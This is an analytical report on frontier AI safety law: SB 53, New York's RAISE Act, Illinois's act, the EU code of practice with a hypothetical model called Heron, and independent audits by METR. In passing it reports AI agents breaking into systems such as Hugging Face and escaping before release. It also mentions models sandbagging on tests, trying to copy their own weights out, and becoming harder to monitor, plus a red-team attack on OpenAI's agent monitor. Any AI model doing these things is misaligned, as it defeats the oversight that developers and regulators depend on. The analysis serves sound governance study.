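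SB 53 has no rule for resolving ambiguity in a company's policy. OpenAI tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. If regulators accept clarifications made at release, a developer can narrow a rule just before the rule applies. Regulators could instead treat a clarification that narrows a safeguard as a material change to the framework, which the developer has to justify publicly.

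### SB 53, duty by duty

The duties all refer to catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines this narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The framework would not have to address the risk of a model helping thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, because no single incident would be large enough.

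**The framework.** A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework has to describe how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards follow, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It also has to describe the developer's approach to:

- industry, national and international standards
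- outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model parameters
- safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use
- updates to the framework itself

The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" these topics, so the statute sets no minimum. A company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that it consults outside assessors whenever it considers this useful. It could then go years without consulting one and still be following its policy.

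Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Because developers can publish the report at the moment of release, outsiders may have no chance to object before the public has the model.

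No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A company would break this rule if it reported that outside experts had found no serious risk when they had warned of one, even if its framework never required outside experts. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

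**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

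A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who prepares training data might happen to see alarming test results. If the results show that the company lied in a transparency report, California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer, because the lie broke a statute. If they show a grave danger that breaks no law, probably neither that law nor the protection for covered employees applies.

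The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for six months might have committed one violation or many. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

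### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of this text. The table gives the main differences, apart from incident reporting.

| Matter | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Content of framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | How it "handles" each topic, "in detail" | As in California |
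| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with special court remedies | None in the act | Yes, without those remedies |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |

The words "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could matter a great deal, because they give officials grounds to reject a framework that merely mentions each topic. The Act also allows the Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The attorney general sues for the large penalties.

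New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that fails to file a statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Of the three laws, Illinois's adds the most. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks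 compliance with the act, which includes following the company's own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass every year. The act also requires large developers to publish risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare models.

### Why let developers write the rules?

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, gives the main case for this design. Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators face an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. It requires them to disclose the evidence behind their choices, and government bodies verify the disclosures. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

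The argument depends first on developers knowing more about their models than anyone else does, which is largely true because they see unfinished versions, internal logs and failed tests. This knowledge is a good reason to let them design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable, because the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe while the company would keep the profits from an early release.

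The methods are also immature, so a test written into law might soon be useless. Anthropic went through eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. The RAISE Act took nine months to get from its first passage to its final text, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislation moving at that pace could not have kept up with Anthropic's revisions. But a company that can revise its own policy to improve a poor test can also remove a test it finds inconvenient.

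Disclosure is meant to let outsiders compare companies, but this works only if the companies measure similar things. For example, one developer might set its biological threshold at helping a novice make a known virus, and another at helping an expert design a new one. Both could report that their models are below their own thresholds, but the first result would be much more reassuring. The state laws don't require common thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

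Publication also gives the attorney general something to enforce. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Audits would address much of this objection, but they wouldn't change what companies choose to promise. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks a commitment to withhold any model with five successes in 50 attempts, but would find it much harder to sue over a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer policies, though customers and investors may push for specific ones.

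### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment, a change Semafor describes as a shift from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

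Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

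Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety without interfering much with its business plans. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, or even some harm. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and a commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing hurts the company. The competition argument supports a law that binds every developer much better than it supports leaving each one to its own policy.

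SB 53 had been in force for 54 days when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the law probably didn't make the policy's pause commitment enforceable. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and Anthropic (2026) still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore make its boldest promises outside the document that the attorney general can enforce. The ban on misleading statements covers those promises, but a company that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

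Suppose instead that a developer had put the pause in its SB 53 framework. On 10 May its new model crosses the threshold. On 11 May the developer deletes the pause from the framework, and on 12 May it releases the model. The statute gives it 30 days from the change, until 10 June, to publish the new framework and a justification. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and "our competitors are not pausing" would count as a justification. The attorney general could argue that leaving the old policy online while releasing the model misled the public, but the developer could avoid that argument by publishing the new version on 11 May.

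The New York and Illinois laws have the same 30-day rule. All three laws would expose the change to public criticism, which a purely voluntary system doesn't guarantee, but none would preserve the safeguard. A legislature could mostly fix this by delaying any change that weakens a framework, for example by applying it only to models whose training starts after publication. It could also set a minimum standard for all frameworks. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The baseline standards that the Governor of California announced in November might provide one. They followed a September 2026 executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, among other things.

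### Complaints and investigations so far

Only California's framework duty had taken effect by December 2026, so the evidence on compliance covers less than a year in one state. The Midas Project's allegation is the clearest test of the duty to follow a framework, but it rests on the group's reading of OpenAI's published documents. An outside group can compare a company's promises with its reports but can't check which safeguards were actually running.

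The other major case followed the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the law's failure to cover the incident was a mistake, according to Pho. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, but does not name SB 53 as the basis for the inquiry. Attorneys general from several states also wrote to the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws.

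SB 53 could still matter in the Californian investigation because a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, even if nobody was hurt and the developer had no duty to report the incident. Bonta's office would need to show that OpenAI's framework covered the models involved and that OpenAI failed to apply a safeguard it had promised there. The office could subpoena the internal records needed to prove this, which a watchdog group has no power to do.

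From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised information each year about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers were following their frameworks or that few of the employees who noticed a problem qualified for protection.

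## The European duty to assess and reduce systemic risk

Under California's SB 53, a developer that writes a weak safety framework and follows it has obeyed the law. The EU's stricter AI Act requires a provider whose model poses systemic risk to reduce that risk, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, judges whether the provider has done enough. Public disclosure matters less in this system because the most detailed documents go to the regulator.

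### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including models far from the frontier. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Meeting these duties does not prevent a provider from releasing a very dangerous model. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation and explanation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

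Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above the compute threshold. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Above all, it must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". This covers risks from developing, selling and using the model.

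The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and the harm needn't come from a single incident. A model that helped with thousands of separate frauds could therefore pose a systemic risk in Europe, although SB 53 doesn't cover them.

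The drawback is that neither article specifies how much risk is too much. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### One model under the code of practice

The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how the commitments work. It is good at programming and at planning laboratory work, and its provider has signed the code.

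On 1 February 2027, the provider notifies the Commission that Heron will pass the compute threshold. It plans to release the model on 1 June. The provider has four weeks, until 1 March, to approve a safety framework, and must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets out risk tiers and the safeguards for each. It must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. This forecast, which SB 53 does not require, could give a regulator months of warning.

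**Identifying the risks.** The provider must examine four named risks, even if it doubts that they apply to Heron:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making such weapons much easier to obtain
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

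The code's description of cyberattacks mentioned automated discovery of software weaknesses nine months before Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could do this. The provider must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code specifies and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. In one of Heron's scenarios, a person with little training uses the model to grow a dangerous virus.

To analyse each systemic risk, the provider gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most tests.

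Heron's testers ask 80 novices to plan how to grow a harmless virus. Of the 40 who can use Heron, 12 produce a workable plan, compared with 4 of the 40 who have only the internet. Heron therefore raises the success rate from 10 to 30 percent.

**Deciding what is acceptable.** For each of the four named risks, the provider must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Heron's provider has set its top biological tier at a 25-point increase in success rate. Heron seems to fall short of that, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. The code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertain measurements, so the provider should treat Heron as if it had reached the tier. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 17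 to 23 points, but a trial that large would be slow and expensive.

**Reducing the risk.** The provider may continue to develop, sell or use Heron only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold back the model, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Heron's provider installs a filter that blocks help with dangerous viruses, and gives unfiltered access only to laboratories it has vetted. It then hires experts to help a new group of novices get past the filter. This time Heron adds only 5 points, and the provider accepts the remaining risk.

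**Securing the weights.** A thief who copied Heron's weights (its parameters) could run the model without the filter. The provider therefore has to protect them against insiders and against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. "Insiders" includes AI models that might try to copy themselves out. The code also requires protection against "other expected threat actors", but it doesn't name foreign intelligence services, which could spend far more, so the provider has to decide whether it expects them to attack. A provider can skip the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download.

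**Reporting to the AI Office.** By 1 June the provider must give the AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 June, as long as it supplies an interim version without delay. The provider has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code is weaker here than SB 53, which always requires a public report on a new frontier model.

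The other commitments cover responsibilities within the company, incident reports and record-keeping. The provider can skip the independent outside evaluation if a later version of Heron scores no higher than a model the provider has already shown to be safe, and nothing else suggests greater risk.

The table separates what the code specifies from what Heron's provider decides for itself.

| Step | Specified by the code | Decided by the provider |
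|---|---|---|
| Identify | Four named risks and five broad types to search | Whether any other risk is systemic |
| Analyse | State-of-the-art tests; protection against underperformance | Which tests to run and how to estimate the risk |
| Accept | Measurable tiers for the named risks; a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Reduce | Safeguards that withstand attack | Which safeguards to use |
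| Secure | Protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups | Whether to defend against foreign governments |
| Report | Contents and deadlines | How to justify the decision to go ahead |

The most important decision is where to put the tiers. If Heron's provider had put the top tier at 45 points, it could have released the model without a filter after the first trial. The code requires the provider to justify the figure but doesn't supply one, so two signatories could choose very different figures for the same danger.

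SB 53 has the same weakness, but the European rules offer a remedy. Suppose the provider raises the tier from 25 to 45 points in May because its competitors are moving faster. In California it would only have to follow the new version. In Europe it would have to send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. Article 55 would still require it to mitigate the risk, and the Commission could find that a 45-point tier does not do so.

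### Signatories, non-signatories and fines

Signing the code is optional, but providers must comply with Article 55 either way. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who demonstrate compliance in other ways. But the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so Heron's provider could complete every step and still be found to have inadequate safeguards.

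A formal European standard would give providers a firmer position, because under Articles 53 and 55 the Commission would have to start from the presumption that a provider following it complies on the points it covers. Providers can rely on the code until a standard appears, which may take a long time. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards for them were late.

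The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the seven frontier developers that Sexton counted in May 2026, only Meta and DeepSeek are missing from the list.

*Article 55* requires a company that hasn't signed the code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", but the Act doesn't define "adequate". Meta, for example, could use its own risk categories and tests, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they met each duty in the article. The code probably still affects companies that refused to sign it, because it would be the Commission's most obvious benchmark, and a company that did much less would need a good explanation.

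The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but frontier developers replace their models so quickly that few important ones will benefit from the extra time.

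### A danger the code does not name

Suppose some months after the release, a customer discovers that Heron can design sequences of lawful trades that force other investors to sell. A user with enough money could use them to set off a crash in European bond markets. The user wouldn't need to break into a computer or deceive anyone, and Heron would be doing what its user asked, so none of the four named risks covers this case.

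The duty in Article 55 still applies, because it covers any systemic risk. The code also requires signatories to look for five broad types of risk, including risks to society as a whole, and economic security is among the examples they must draw on. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes autonomous operation and long-term planning but not financial trading. But the list is explicitly incomplete, and signatories agree to interpret the code according to its purpose.

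Once the provider has good reason to think that its original justification no longer holds, it must update the model report within a "reasonable" time. It would then have to analyse the new risk like any other. If it found the risk unacceptable, it could not leave Heron on the market unchanged.

Whether the provider gets that far depends largely on its own judgement. In this example, a customer found the ability, and the provider might well have missed it. The code requires open-ended testing, but as part of studying each risk the provider has already identified, so a team testing Heron's skill in virology and hacking may never check whether it can trade bonds.

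The provider could also conclude that the risk isn't systemic. It might argue that hedge funds already have software that looks for such trades, so the danger isn't specific to the most advanced models. If it accepted that the risk was systemic, it could still decide that measurable tiers were unsuitable and use some other test of acceptability. The code doesn't allow other tests in place of tiers for the four named risks.

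The AI Office can correct a provider's bad judgement in two ways without a formal order. The model report must describe how the provider searched for risks, so officials can see whether it considered financial markets. Signatories must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The Office could therefore oblige every signatory to consider a danger to bond markets by writing to them about it, without changing the code. Under SB 53, a market crash that a human trader caused with a model's help would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, and officials couldn't change that by writing to developers.

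### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly concerns other parts of the Act. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law firm Steptoe writes that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks each amended passage, shows no change to Article 53.

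The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 providers received one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

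On 11 September, after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

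*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked the two companies more questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As far as the public record shows, the AI Office had only requested information by early December, so nobody yet knows how much risk it will accept.

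The investigation may also show whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Constantin reports that lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Testing a model that the company intends to sell does not seem to fit that description.

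The companies have a better argument in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. On that reading, Article 55 would not apply to a model that escaped before its release. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The companies could answer that "development" means further work on models already on the market. The outcome may depend largely on whether the escaped models, or earlier versions of them, were already available in Europe.

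The European Commission's published guidelines can't settle this. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Objections from industry and civil society

In July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the company would not sign the code because the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

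The complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators, while the code usually does. Meta hasn't signed the code, so it can decline to use them, though the Commission might then expect it to show that its own tests were as reliable. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for staying out, because a company outside the code has only the Act's much vaguer wording to work from.

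Most of the code's methods existed before the experts wrote it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with the commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Capability thresholds come from the companies' own policies, and Meta itself signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. The EU added a regulator that can reject a company's reasoning, which is presumably what worries companies most.

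Evaluations on this scale are expensive, which is a concern for smaller companies. The code lets small and medium-sized companies send less detailed model reports, and they can ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators. They still have to do the risk assessment. A small company with a dangerous model can cause as much harm as a large one, so a full exemption would be hard to justify.

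Civil society groups mostly object that the system trusts companies too much. Uuk describes an open letter from the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market.

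The code does limit this reliance on companies' own statements. Outside evaluators test most new frontier models, and the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Only a few providers have models with systemic risk, so 36 people could read the reports carefully, but repeating the tests would take far more work.

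Heron's first trial shows why reading the model report may not be enough. The report's five random samples would show what some novices asked and how Heron answered, but not whether the provider had recruited unusually weak students, which would have made Heron look less helpful than it is. The AI Office would need the full records of the trial to find that out, or its own biologists to run another one.

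## Outside auditors and government testers

Heron's provider ran its own trial and wrote its own report, so someone else has to check both. An independent check can be an audit of whether a company follows its own policy, an evaluation of the model, or an assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate. A company can pass one and fail another, and each requires different access.

### What each check needs

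A compliance auditor compares what a company did with what it promised in its safety framework. In Heron's case, the auditor would check that the provider ran the trial as planned, gave unfiltered access only to laboratories it had vetted, and had the right managers approve the release. The auditor would need the unredacted framework, internal records and interviews with staff, but may never need to use Heron. Illinois's audits will mostly be of this kind.

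An evaluator tests the model itself, preferably in a version without filters, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker could unlock. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it 10 business days to send requests to the model and read the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests only as a supplement.

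It is harder to judge whether Heron's filter is adequate given what Heron can do. The assessor needs the provider's evidence, permission to attack the filter, and a standard for how much danger is acceptable. In one such attack exercise, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities.

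In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. The report used a survey of Anthropic's staff that METR considered too small, and it counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong, since Anthropic had published a risk report as its policy promised.

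| Check | Question | Access needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow its policy? | Unredacted policy, internal records, staff | Whether the policy is any good |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | The model, preferably without filters, and enough time | Whether the testers found everything, and whether the safeguards work |
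| Adequacy assessment | Are the safeguards good enough for the danger? | The company's evidence, safeguards to attack, a standard of acceptable risk | Whether the company will keep the safeguards running |

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside checks without settling which kind. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

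1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor

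The external auditor's task goes a little beyond checking compliance, because a control can fail even when staff operate it exactly as written. But the task may not include assessing whether the controls are adequate. A monitor that catches 95 percent of hacking attempts is working, even if nobody designed it to detect a user growing a virus.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the independent board committee to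 review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, with no penalty for missing a deadline. They don't specify what the auditor must examine or when it must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every deadline, even if it gave the auditor no useful access until the summer.

The dates are also in an awkward order, because the auditor could start work a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. If the board committee meets on 31 January, it will probably have only the company's own account to review, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. Still, the deadlines make the pledges easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are.

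Evaluators' answers may not be comparable because their expertise differs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. A consulting firm might know how to check whether managers signed the right forms but not how to judge whether a virology test was hard enough.

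### What METR saw, and what readers can see

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". METR's work at the company that autumn is the most detailed public example of deep access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

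Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms of METR's review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

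*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

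Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

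Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is plausible, since an account of how one laboratory sped up would help others do the same. But Anthropic would also want to keep this information from competitors for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell how much each motive counted. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

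A reader can still learn who did the work, what kinds of evidence they saw, and that most of them believed the main conclusion afterwards, but can't check whether the evidence supports it. METR's published benchmark analysis puts the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. Without relying on METR's judgment, a reader can't tell whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled.

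METR's access revealed something that outsiders could not have found themselves. In its public August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. Brinsa writes that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

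Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier work. METR (2025) judged the redactions in a previous Anthropic report to be justified on balance. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it flags. The pilot concerned the danger of AI agents operating without human knowledge, and information about that is less useful to a competitor than details of how a company trains its models. If that explains the difference, the public will see least of the evidence on how fast AI is advancing.

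### How independent is an assessor?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

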